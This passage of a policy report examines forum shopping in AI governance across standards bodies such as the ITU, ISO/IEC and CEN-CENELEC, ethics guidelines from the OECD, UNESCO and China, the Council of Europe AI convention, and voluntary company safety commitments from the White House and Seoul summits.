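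A harder test will come if the Finnish and Norwegian proposal leads to an institution with real verification powers. Governments would then have a strict body to avoid, and China or the United States could cite its own organisation or coalition as a reason to stay out. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa would be worth watching because they have asked for the strict body and already belong to the other organisation.

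## Technical standards bodies

Governments decide whether to join an organisation such as WAICO, but companies have more direct influence in technical standards bodies, where their employees help draft the rules and can often choose which body to work in.

A technical standard is an agreed document that describes how to make, measure, test or manage something. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) distinguishes product standards, such as the dimensions of a shipping container, from process standards, such as a procedure for keeping data secure. Most standards are voluntary, but a government can write one into law and a customer can require it in a contract.

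### Who belongs and who votes

The main bodies working on AI differ in who can join and who decides:

- ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) consist of national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, with one vote per country. A company usually takes part through the national body of a country where it has an office. ISO and the IEC write their AI standards in a joint subcommittee called SC 42.
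- The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency with 194 member states. Companies can join and submit proposals, but only governments have a formal vote.
- The IEEE is a professional association of engineers, best known for the Wi-Fi and Ethernet standards. In most of its AI projects people take part and vote as individuals, and governments have less influence than at ISO.
- CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and the IEC. National standards bodies vote, with more weight for larger countries, and must then adopt the result as a national standard. Four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental groups can join the discussions but have no vote.

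A multinational company can join several national bodies at once and send people to the ITU and the IEEE, which few campaign groups can afford to do.

### Facial recognition at the ITU

In late 2019 the Financial Times's *Chinese tech groups shaping UN facial recognition standards* reported, from leaked documents, that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition, video monitoring and the surveillance of cities and vehicles. One draft required systems to store people's facial features, including their race and skin colour, in a database, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards*. Human rights lawyers complained that the proposals went beyond technical specifications into policy recommendations.

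The ITU suited the Chinese companies drafting biometric surveillance standards because developing countries, where the companies hoped to sell their equipment, often adopt ITU standards as policy. The companies also faced less competition at the ITU. Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses* notes that European and North American companies were heavily involved in the IEEE and in the bodies that write internet and mobile phone standards.

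Reports that companies proposed facial recognition standards at the ITU are good evidence that they choose venues where they have influence, but weaker evidence that they were avoiding strict rules. The IEEE was working on facial recognition in the same year, but its project was about measuring accuracy and would not obviously have restricted surveillance. A company that already sells a certain kind of system gains when an international standard describes it, whether or not the standard is lenient. The reports also appeared before the ITU had approved the drafts, so they don't show whether governments accepted the proposals. The more worrying possibility is that a body with more privacy experts would have refused to consider a database of people's race at all.

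### Cihon's case for international standards

Cihon published his report in April 2019, the year before he and two colleagues assessed the case for a central AI body. He feared that governments competing for AI companies would start a race to the bottom. He acknowledged that researchers seldom observe such races, because laws and corporate investments change slowly, but he thought the stakes in AI made this inertia less likely to last. International standards could help by spreading good practices and giving rival laboratories and governments a common framework that made it easier to trust each other. Standards bodies already existed, so this didn't require a new organisation.

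Some technical standards more or less enforce themselves, while others need outside enforcement. A phone is more useful if it can call other phones, so once manufacturers agree on a standard, they have a strong incentive to keep to it. But a factory saves money by ignoring a pollution standard, while others bear the harm. Many AI safety standards are probably closer to pollution standards.

Suppose two AI laboratories can each run a safety test that costs the laboratory running it 3 and benefits both by 2, since an accident at either would hurt the whole industry. If both run the test, each gains 1. But whatever the other does, a laboratory saves 3 and loses only 2 by skipping its own test, so neither runs it and neither gains anything. If customers will pay an extra 2 to a laboratory certified as having run the test, running it becomes worthwhile whatever the other does, and each laboratory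 gains 3.

A second standards body could undo this. Suppose it issues a certificate for a useless test that costs 0.5, and customers accept either certificate. Each laboratory would do 0.5 better with the useless test, whatever the other chose, so both would take it and end up with 1.5 instead of 3. In this invented example, the harm comes from customers accepting either certificate. If they insisted on the strict one, the second body would make no difference.

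According to Cihon, governments can make companies follow a voluntary standard by requiring it in regulations or when they buy products, and large companies can require it of their suppliers. WTO rules also tell governments to base their product regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. But according to a 2015 WTO brochure, there had been about 25,000 notices of national measures and only 6 formal disputes, and the rules do not cover standards for fundamental research. Cihon's example of success was ISO's environmental management standard. Companies in 171 countries held more than 360,000 certificates for it in 2017, although certification could cost more than $100,000 per facility. He added that the standard had clearly not solved the larger environmental problems.

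He advised AI researchers to favor SC 42 over the IEEE for long-term work, although the IEEE had started earlier and its projects were further along. Governments already wrote ISO standards into their regulations, and he could find no case of a government doing so with an IEEE standard. Researchers who follow this advice are choosing a venue because its rules are more likely to bind.

He also found that the standards work focused on market efficiency at ISO and the IEC and on ethics at the IEEE, and that leading AI laboratories were absent from it. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) still cited this finding five years later when discussing safety standards for the most advanced models.

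### Why the EU turned down the ISO standard

The EU's AI Act sets general requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and leaves the technical details to "harmonised standards". Companies do not have to use these standards, but once the European Commission has listed one in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a company following it complies with the part of the law that the standard covers.

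In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the EU's AI Act. Article 17 of the act requires a quality management system, meaning a company's documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its product. ISO and the IEC published a management standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in the same year. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), American companies pushed hard for CEN and CENELEC to use it for Article 17. The organisation campaigns against corporate lobbying and relied partly on anonymous interviews, but the Commission and the chair of the European committee confirmed that the standard did not fit.

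In ISO/IEC 42001, risk means risk to the organisation, whereas in the AI Act it means risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If recruitment software wrongly rejected qualified older applicants, a company following the ISO approach could weigh the harm to them against its own commercial opportunities. Under the act, that harm counts even if the software is good for business.

The ISO standard also deals with how an organisation manages AI in general, while the act regulates particular products. A company could therefore have good management processes and still sell a system that breaks the law. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, that it had assessed the ISO standard and ruled it unsuitable for Article 17.

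The Commission acted like a customer in the earlier example who refuses the cheaper certificate. Companies can still obtain an ISO certificate for other purposes, but it does not give them the presumption that they comply with Article 17.

### Whether the companies were forum shopping

This dispute comes closer to harmful forum shopping than the ITU case. Companies could promote an international text or help write a European one, which was likely to be stricter. Some testimony also concerns motive. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the European committee, told Corporate Europe Observatory that many participants "prefer standards that focus on best practice rather than enforceable requirements". An anonymous expert said that requirements cost industry a lot of money and that lobbying had often limited ISO and IEC texts to recommendations.

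A company selling in fifty countries also has a legitimate reason to want a single standard. Under their cooperation agreements with ISO and the IEC, CEN and CENELEC give priority to international work that meets European legal and market needs. Using ISO/IEC 42001 was therefore the normal first option, and its supporters did not have to bypass the usual process to propose it.

The attempt failed on substance, since the committee eventually agreed to go through the ISO text line by line and depart from it where necessary. But Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the argument delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. Cihon and colleagues had warned in 2020 that forum shopping could delay rules as well as weaken them. In 2026 the EU postponed the act's duties for high-risk systems, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* gives the late standards as one of the reasons.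 Some interviewees suspected that large companies had delayed the work on purpose, but they offered no proof. The committee also had many other difficulties, including the lack of any precedent for turning fundamental rights into technical specifications.

### Where the European work stands

By October 2025 the standards were so late that CEN and CENELEC adopted a measure that their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional and temporary. If a draft does well in its public enquiry, when national members and others comment on it, the two bodies skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next version.

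The quality management standard, EN 18286, was the first to be completed. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October after the Commission listed it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything", which seems overstated because it covers one article of the AI Act.

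Most of the other standards are unfinished. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed risk management, human oversight, transparency, cybersecurity, bias and dataset quality among the subjects in preparation. The risk management draft only went out for enquiry in May. iTeh Standards' catalogue gives planned publication dates of January 2027 for the cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, and May 2027 for the logging standard, *prEN 18229-1*. Each standard will then need the Commission's approval before it has legal effect.

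### Companies in the committees

CEN and CENELEC do not publish the names or employers of the members of their joint AI committee, JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other websites and found 143 people who seemed to belong to it. Of these, 55 per cent worked for companies (54 people) or consultancies (24). Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society organisations. Nearly a quarter of the company employees represented American firms, including four current employees each from Microsoft and IBM.

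The Commission cites a questionnaire from March 2025 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. But two months earlier it had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority. Part of the difference may come from how each side classified consultants. Neither count is complete, since the committee has more than 200 experts and a questionnaire covers only the people who answer it.

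Influence over a standard may depend more on who has time to write than on how many people attend. An official on one national committee said about twenty people really followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. Another expert described a meeting where people from seven countries made much the same point, and later found out that they all had the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. Delegates must present their national body's agreed position, but in both France and Britain, more than half the members of the national AI committee came from industry. Only two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society.

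Large companies therefore have less need to shop for a forum than the theory suggests, because they can work in all of them. For example, the same Microsoft employee edited both ISO/IEC 42001 and the European quality management standard. Consumer groups and trade unions have a guaranteed place in the European discussions but no automatic right to attend ISO's. This fits the 2020 argument that having many forums favours those who can afford to send people to every meeting.

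Some of the evidence points the other way. An organisation for small businesses leads the working group that wrote the quality management standard, and a trade union representative chairs the task group on inclusiveness. Companies also have expertise that the committee needs. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission in November 2026 and judged its review of finished standards meaningful, but suggested ways to make the drafting more transparent. Karen Yeung and co-author Shaw go further in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, proposing that the Commission itself lead the work on politically contested digital standards.

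### Shared texts and excluded bodies

Despite the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, the European and international bodies coordinate a great deal. In December 2023, 35 per cent of CEN's standards and 81 per cent of CENELEC's were direct adoptions of ISO or IEC texts. JTC 21's remit includes considering whether to adopt the work of SC 42, and more than a third of the standards it was developing in late 2024 closely resembled international ones. Many experts sit on both committees.

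The European and international bodies have also tried writing a standard together. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, describes the quality management standard as "home-grown", while a standard on logging, the records an AI system keeps of its own operation, was being developed as a joint European and international document. By July 2026 JTC 21 also had a separate European draft on logging, so the joint text may not have covered everything the AI Act requires.

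Cihon and colleagues asked whether bodies were complementing each other, and a European committee that starts from an international text is what they hoped to find. The drawback is that whoever wrote that text has already influenced the European rule. The committee's experts had to remove ISO's definition of risk from their own drafts, and one of them said nobody in SC 42 had challenged the definition until the European committee needed it for a law.

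The EU recognises a third standards organisation, ETSI, which companies can join directly. The Commission left ETSI out of its request for AI standards, reportedly because American and Chinese firms had too much influence in it. The German industry association Bitkom objected to the exclusion in *Standardisation Request AI*. The American think tank ITIF had already criticised the EU's general treatment of ETSI in *How the EU Is Using Technology Standards as a Protectionist Tool* (2022), calling the fear of foreign influence unfounded. If the reported reason is right, the EU was also forum shopping, in its case to keep control of its rules.

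Companies excluded from one standards body can still take part in others. When the EU considered barring "high-risk" suppliers from European work on cybersecurity standards, ETSI warned that those suppliers could still help write the international versions at the ITU, ISO and the IEC (Help Net Security, *EU cybersecurity standards are at risk if supplier ban passes*). CEN and CENELEC might then adopt some of those texts as European standards.

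## Statements of AI principles and the treaty that followed

Statements of AI principles list values that their authors think AI should respect, such as fairness, privacy and safety. They are more general than technical standards, which specify what companies should test or document. By 2019 governments, companies, professional associations and campaign groups had published dozens of these statements, and very few had any legal force. If having many authors leads to conflicting rules, as Cihon and colleagues feared, conflicts should be easy to find among them.

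### What 84 guidelines had in common

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) made the best-known comparison of AI guidelines. There was no database of these guidelines, so they searched in stages. They found 27 documents through existing collections of links, another 28 through Google searches, and 17 more in the references of those documents. They kept looking until 23 April 2019 and added 12, for a total of 84. Companies had issued 19 of these and government agencies 18.

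One researcher attached 3,457 short labels to passages in the documents, and 1,180 of these labels concerned ethical principles. Two researchers then sorted these labels into 11 principles. No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73, followed by justice and fairness in 68. Only 14 documents covered sustainability, and 6 covered solidarity.

The groups are broad. A document counts towards transparency if it mentions explainability, disclosure, communication or any of several related ideas. One company's promise to publish its source code would count, and so would another's promise only to tell customers when they are dealing with a machine, though the two promises have little in common.

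Jobin and colleagues found differences like this throughout. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations mostly wanted audits to make AI transparent, while companies tended to suggest technical solutions. Companies also wrote much less about discrimination than about fairness and bias. Few authors defined responsibility, and different authors assigned it to developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry. They also disagreed on whether an AI system could itself be accountable in the way a person is.

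Some of the recommended measures conflict directly. Training a system on larger and more varied data can make it less biased, but many guidelines also call for giving people more control over their data. A developer whose face recognition system works badly for a minority needs more photographs of its members, who may refuse to provide them. Some guidelines call for avoiding harm regardless of the benefits, while others call for weighing risks against benefits. The guidelines seldom make clear which principle should take priority.

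Having many authors only partly explains this conflict between principles. Anyone who wants both unbiased systems and strong control over personal data faces it, and so would a single world body writing a single list. That body could settle the conflict by ranking the principles, but its members might find it easier to agree on a list without a ranking.

The sample covers only documents in English, German, French, Italian and Greek, and none of the 84 came from a Chinese, African or South American organisation. The United States and Britain together produced 34. RealKM (2019), a website on knowledge management, notes that the Beijing AI Principles, from a group of Chinese institutes and companies, appeared too late for the study but seem consistent with its 11 principles.

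### A second count

Fjeld, Achten and colleagues (2020), in *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, repeated the exercise at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center with a different method. They chose 36 prominent documents, including several from China, and found 47 individual principles, which they grouped into eight themes. Five of these roughly match the most common principles in the earlier study:

| Principle | Jobin and colleagues, 84 documents | Fjeld and colleagues, 36 documents |
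|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 87% | 94% |
| Fairness | 81% | 100% |
| Responsibility or accountability | 71% | 97% |
| Avoiding harm, or safety and security | 71% | 81% |
| Privacy | 56% | 97% |

The same words rank highest in both studies, which makes it less likely that either team created the pattern through its own choice of labels. But the studies differ widely on privacy. The selection of documents probably explains much of this difference, since prominent documents tend to be general statements, while the larger collection included narrow ones on subjects such as employment or medical imaging. The two teams also defined their categories differently. How much agreement a study finds therefore depends a good deal on which documents it counts.

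Human control of technology, another of the eight themes, appeared in only 69 per cent of the Harvard documents. Fjeld and colleagues saw a "normative core" in the principles, but they also described notable differences in interpretation and called the global conversation fractured.

### Ethics shopping

With so many lists available, a company might choose one that requires no change in its behaviour. The philosopher Luciano Floridi called this ethics shopping. *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics* (Floridi, 2019) defines it as choosing, adapting or revising principles to justify existing behaviour, instead of changing the behaviour to meet a public standard. For example, a company that trains its models on customers' private messages could have adopted any of the 37 lists, out of the 84, that had no privacy principle.

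The term "ethics shopping" slightly predates Floridi's use of it and first had a different meaning. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, takes it from the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission. In early 2018 the group warned that a patchwork of regulations could lead to ethics shopping, meaning that companies would move AI work to places with lower standards. This is regulatory arbitrage, whereas a company that shops for ethics in Floridi's sense stays where it is and changes only what it says about itself.

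Floridi uses a separate term, ethics dumping, for moving research abroad and importing the results. In his example, a company trains a face recognition system on people's data in a country with weak privacy law, in a way that the GDPR would forbid, and then uses the system in the EU. This company has something definite to gain because it escapes a law, whereas the ethics shopper escapes only criticism, since nobody could have forced it to follow the stricter list.

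Floridi also raised an objection to his own idea. He and his colleagues had compared several sets of principles and found that much of the variety was in the wording. If the lists mostly agree, a company gains little by choosing among them. He answered that the wording is loose enough for a company to mix principles and interpret them as it likes. His answer seems right, but it weakens the case against many lists, since a company could interpret a single vague list just as freely.

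His stronger argument for a shared list is that outsiders could compare companies more easily. He recommended the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines as that list and disclosed that he belonged to the expert group that wrote them. A shared list would at least stop a company from leaving out a principle without anybody noticing.

It is harder to establish whether ethics shopping happens. Floridi presents it as a risk that people had already met or could foresee, but he does not document a case. Wagner describes a conference at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team kept stressing how ethically the company behaved, while avoiding any responsibility for a scandal in which it had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, and blaming the British government. If Wagner's account is fair, this is a good example of using ethics to deflect criticism, but it doesn't show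 that the company had picked its principles to fit what it was doing.

In the 84 guidelines, companies preferred technical remedies to audits, which would have cost them more and exposed them to outside scrutiny. This suggests self-interest, but engineers may simply propose the remedies they know best.

Google's principles may be the closest public case to ethics shopping. The company published them in 2018, after employees protested its work on a Pentagon drone project, and ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025 it dropped both exclusions. Floridi's definition covers revising one's principles, and the change gave Google more freedom to work for armies and security agencies. The change would count as ethics shopping if Google made it to justify work it was already doing, but that would be hard to establish without internal documents.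 Google also didn't need competing lists of principles to choose from, because it could edit its own list.

Floridi and Wagner also worried that principles would replace law. Floridi calls it ethics lobbying when companies use voluntary ethics to delay or weaken legislation. Wagner complained that the European Commission was turning fundamental rights, which were already law, into unenforceable guidelines. He proposed that any serious set of principles involve outsiders early, allow independent oversight, and explain what happens when it conflicts with existing law. The EU adopted the AI Act six years later, so guidelines did not replace legislation there, though they may have delayed it.

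### What the OECD, UNESCO and China agreed to

Governments' AI principles might matter more than a company's because governments can turn theirs into law. The OECD adopted its principles in May 2019. A month later the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, Russia, India and Saudi Arabia, adopted principles drawn from the OECD's text. UNESCO's 193 members adopted a much longer recommendation in November 2021. China has published several texts, including ethical norms in 2021, the Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 and an action plan in 2025.

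These texts differ most on three points:

| Text | Surveillance | Human oversight | State sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD and G20 (2019) | Privacy is one of the values to respect, with no specific rule on surveillance | Safeguards such as a capacity for human determination, suited to the context | Not a principle |
| UNESCO (2021) | No use of AI for mass surveillance or social scoring | A person or organisation is always responsible, and as a rule AI does not make life-and-death decisions | States may regulate data within their territory, in line with international law |
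| Chinese texts (2021 and 2023) | Protection of personal information, with no specific rule on state surveillance | People can stop a system at any time, and AI always remains under human control | Suppliers respect other countries' sovereignty and obey their laws |

The Chinese wording on human oversight is the most sweeping. The OECD text makes oversight depend more on context, which may be more practical, since people don't review every decision a spam filter makes. A company could probably satisfy all of these texts with the same arrangements.

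The difference in outlook is clearest on sovereignty. According to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, the official principles of China's 2025 action plan are benefiting the people, respect for sovereignty, development, safety and controllability, fairness and inclusiveness, and open cooperation. The OECD principles connect AI with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The two sets of principles can still coexist until a government asks for something that violates its citizens' rights. If a government orders a foreign supplier to help it track everyone who attends a protest, the supplier should probably refuse under UNESCO's recommendation, but probably comply under China's 2023 initiative, under which suppliers should obey local law.

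The two sets of principles therefore conflict, but the same governments endorsed both. China accepted UNESCO's rule against mass surveillance, and in the G20 it accepted that those who develop and use AI should respect human rights and democratic values. It also runs one of the world's largest networks of surveillance cameras. Because UNESCO's recommendation does not bind its members, and governments can disagree about when surveillance becomes "mass" surveillance, China could accept it without changing anything, as could any democracy whose police use face recognition in public.

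A government that dislikes UNESCO's rule also has little reason to shop for a more lenient forum, because it can ignore the rule with almost no consequences. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, report that many researchers consider such international efforts insufficient because they rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles.

### A shared definition of AI

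The official texts have converged on how to define AI, as well as on general values. A law on AI needs a definition so that companies know whether it applies to them. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of human-defined objectives.

The European Commission's draft AI Act of 2021 borrowed part of this definition but added a list of techniques, including machine learning, logic-based systems and statistical methods. Critics thought the list could cover much ordinary software. In November 2023, while the EU was still negotiating, the OECD revised its definition. Under the new wording, an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Its objectives can be implicit and no longer have to be defined by humans, which suits chatbots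 better.

The EU dropped its list of techniques and used almost the same definition as the OECD in the final AI Act. Negotiators at the Council of Europe then used the OECD's definition in their convention on AI, with only small changes in wording. The OECD had itself revised that definition partly with the EU's law in mind. UNESCO declined to adopt a single definition, arguing that any definition would have to change with the technology.

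Cihon and colleagues hoped to see this sort of coordination between separate bodies, and it happened without merging them. It helped that the OECD's members include most of the EU's member states and many of the other countries at the Council of Europe talks. The definition was also easier to share than most rules because, like a telephone standard, it is more useful when others adopt it, and it imposes no obligations by itself.

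Governments can adopt the same definition of AI and still disagree about what it covers. In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on the AI Act's definition that exclude some simpler software, such as basic data processing and very simple prediction systems. Governments outside the EU are free to interpret the definition differently.

### From principles to a treaty

The Council of Europe tried to make principles binding. It set up a committee on AI in 2019, and *AI Ethics Guidelines* (Ienca and Vayena, 2020) reviewed European and global guidelines for that committee in June 2020. A second committee negotiated the treaty. All 46 Council of Europe members took part, along with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, Canada and Japan.

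The Council of Europe adopted the resulting treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, on 17 May 2024. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), it covers the whole life of an AI system, from design to decommissioning, and is open to countries outside Europe. Its principles, which resemble those in the guidelines, are dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and safe innovation.

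The convention adds duties to these principles. Governments must assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights and democracy, take measures against those risks, and make sure that people whose rights a system has violated can complain and obtain a remedy. They must also report to the other parties on what they have done. But a government may "adopt or maintain" measures, so it can comply by keeping laws it already has, and in many cases it decides for itself what is adequate. The convention sets no fines for governments that do too little. It does not cover national defence, and governments do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security.

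### The choice over private companies

The main dispute was whether the treaty should cover companies. A draft from January 2023 covered both public and private actors. According to press reports from the negotiations, the United States was the leading supporter of limiting the treaty to public bodies, and Britain and Canada sided with it. The European Commission wanted companies included.

The compromise is in Article 3. Every party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, it must address the risks in a way that fits the convention's purpose, either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies.

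This is weaker than the original draft, but a party that did nothing about companies would still break the treaty. Each party largely decides what counts as appropriate, and the convention provides no court to overrule it. The title of *Europe Introduces Mandatory Rules for Public Authorities Regarding Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Ukrainian legal news site SUD.UA, accurately describes the firmer part of the treaty.

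The United States had commercial reasons to want this, since most of the leading developers are based there. It also had a practical reason, because Congress had passed no general law on how companies may use AI and the government would have struggled to promise that the treaty's obligations would apply to them. The motives are hard to establish because the negotiating positions were not public and the drafting group met without campaign groups.

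This was not forum shopping. The United States obtained weaker terms within a single negotiation because the other negotiators wanted its signature. It would have lost little by staying out, so it did not need a rival body. The EU was in a similar position for the opposite reason. It was about to have a strict law of its own, so a weak treaty would not leave its citizens less protected.

### Who has joined

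The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories. These are the EU, 15 other members of the Council of Europe, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine, and five states from outside the Council, namely the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. Albania signed most recently, in June 2026. The EU signed for its 27 members, so they are not listed separately. Of the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU, only Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey have not signed. Serbia joined WAICO, though the two decisions may be unrelated.

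A government that signs the treaty shows that it intends to join, but it is not bound until it ratifies. So far only the EU has ratified, on 15 May 2026. The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe, according to Eunews. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Four more parties must ratify before the convention binds anyone.

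Treaties are often slow, so this is not necessarily a failure. The Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime, which had the same conditions for entry into force, opened for signature in November 2001 and took effect 31 months later, in July 2004. The AI convention had been open for 27 months in early December 2026. Because it takes effect about three months after the fifth ratification, it will take at least as long as the cybercrime convention did, give or take a few weeks.

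Only three parties have declared how they will deal with private companies. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them. The EU will apply them through the AI Act and other relevant EU laws. Ukraine will take other appropriate measures, which it does not specify. The Dutch Treaty Database shows no declaration from the United States, Britain, Canada or Japan. They can still make one when they ratify, so the absence of a declaration does not indicate which option they would choose.

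If all three declarations take effect, a company working in Norway and Ukraine could have different duties under the same treaty. Some differences would remain even if both governments had chosen the same option, because the obligations are so general.

### Whether agreement depended on asking for little

Much of the evidence suggests that governments agreed more readily when the principles were not binding. Governments as different as China, Saudi Arabia and Germany accepted the G20 principles within a month of the OECD adopting its own, and none of them had to change a law. When the Council of Europe drafted a convention that would make principles binding, its scope became a serious dispute. Governments agreed to the convention only after they gained the freedom to decide how to treat companies, and two years later most of them had not ratified it.

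UNESCO's rule against mass surveillance is a partial exception, since it is specific and several governments had reason to dislike it. They may have accepted it only because it was voluntary, but their critics can still quote it.

The EU's AI Act is a better counterexample because it is binding, carries large fines and applies in 27 countries. But the EU can pass such a law by a qualified majority (at least 15 member states with at least 65 per cent of the population) and then apply it in the countries that voted against it. Member states had given the EU that power long before AI was an issue. The Council of Europe cannot bind a government that declines to ratify a treaty, so its negotiators had to offer terms that each government would accept.

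The weaker texts may also have made later agreement easier. Officials who had worked on the OECD's principles already shared a vocabulary and a definition they could reuse. This probably saved some time, although the AI Act's main requirements owe more to the EU's older product safety laws than to any list of principles. The earlier lists probably helped less with the question that caused the most trouble at the Council of Europe, which was how far the rules should reach into private companies. Only 5 of the 84 guidelines that Jobin and colleagues studied were written specifically for the private sector, while 24 were meant for people within the issuing organization, such as members or employees. It remained unclear who should enforce any of the 84.

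## Company safety commitments since 2023

In July 2023 seven AI companies promised the White House they would take certain safety measures, and the White House published the promises with the companies' names. This was more direct than another list of principles because outsiders could compare each company's conduct with its promises. Other governments soon obtained such promises too, and by the end of 2024 a large developer could take part in several of these schemes at once. All the commitments were voluntary, and breaking them carried no legal penalty.

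If having many venues lets companies pick the weakest rules, the effect should be visible in these commitments. All of them were voluntary, so a company could have signed the least demanding one and ignored the others.

### What companies promised, and to whom

The first seven signatories of the voluntary White House commitments were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe eight commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The companies agreed to have people attack their models to find faults (red-teaming) and to share information about risks with each other and with governments. They also agreed to protect their model weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy of a model, and to reward outsiders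 who report flaws. The remaining commitments were to label AI-generated images and sound, publish what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

The first version of the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, which it named. Read literally, it did not cover a company's next model if that model was less powerful than GPT-4. In September 2023, the White House changed the test to models more powerful than the company's own best one.

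In November 2023, at the Bletchley Park summit, eight companies agreed to "deepen" access to their future models before release, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of four major developers had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the access they had agreed to, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

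The G7 also published a code of conduct in 2023, with 11 commitments on subjects such as risk management, data protection and transparency. Companies did not sign it individually, but since February 2025 they have been able to answer a questionnaire on seven areas of their safety work, and the OECD publishes the answers in full. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, grades nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) and treats participation in the questionnaire as a sign of openness.

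The most demanding commitments came from the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government, which co-hosted it with South Korea, announced that 16 companies had signed, including some from China and the Middle East. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai brought the total to 20 in February 2025, a few days before the follow-up summit in Paris. Each company's main promise was to publish a frontier safety framework by the Paris summit. The framework is a policy on how the company will test for and limit severe risks from its strongest models.

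In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed a separate set of safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. The companies promised to assess their models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. Five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025.

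### The same duties in different texts

These schemes overlap by design. The preamble to the Seoul text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), repeats the White House list almost item by item, and the new duties come after it. METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the 12 frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts how many of them contain each element.

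| Duty | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | Restrict access to staff who need it, store weights securely, run a programme to detect insider threats | Invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards, with "robust" controls for unreleased weights | 11 of 12 |
| Risk thresholds | None | Say at what point a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain the choice | 9 of 12 |
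| Stopping | None | Do not develop or deploy a model at all if its risks cannot be kept below the thresholds | 9 of 12 for deployment, 8 of 12 for development |

The White House text is more specific than the Seoul text about protecting model weights. It commits companies to guarding weights against insiders as they do their most valuable trade secrets, whereas the Seoul text mostly commits them to investing in protection. The sixth commitment in the G7 code covers the same subject. A company that kept its White House promise on weights would probably satisfy all three texts, so it had little to gain by signing only one.

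The Seoul text goes much further on thresholds, but each company sets its own. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's framework covers events that could plausibly kill more than a hundred people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The Seoul text allows both thresholds and doesn't require anyone to approve them, though it says companies should take advice from trusted outsiders, including their home governments "as appropriate".

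A company that wanted an easy threshold could write one in the forum it had already joined, so it did not need to look for a more lenient forum.

### How far companies kept their White House promises

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough check of the White House commitments. Using the document's own wording, they divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest through discussion.

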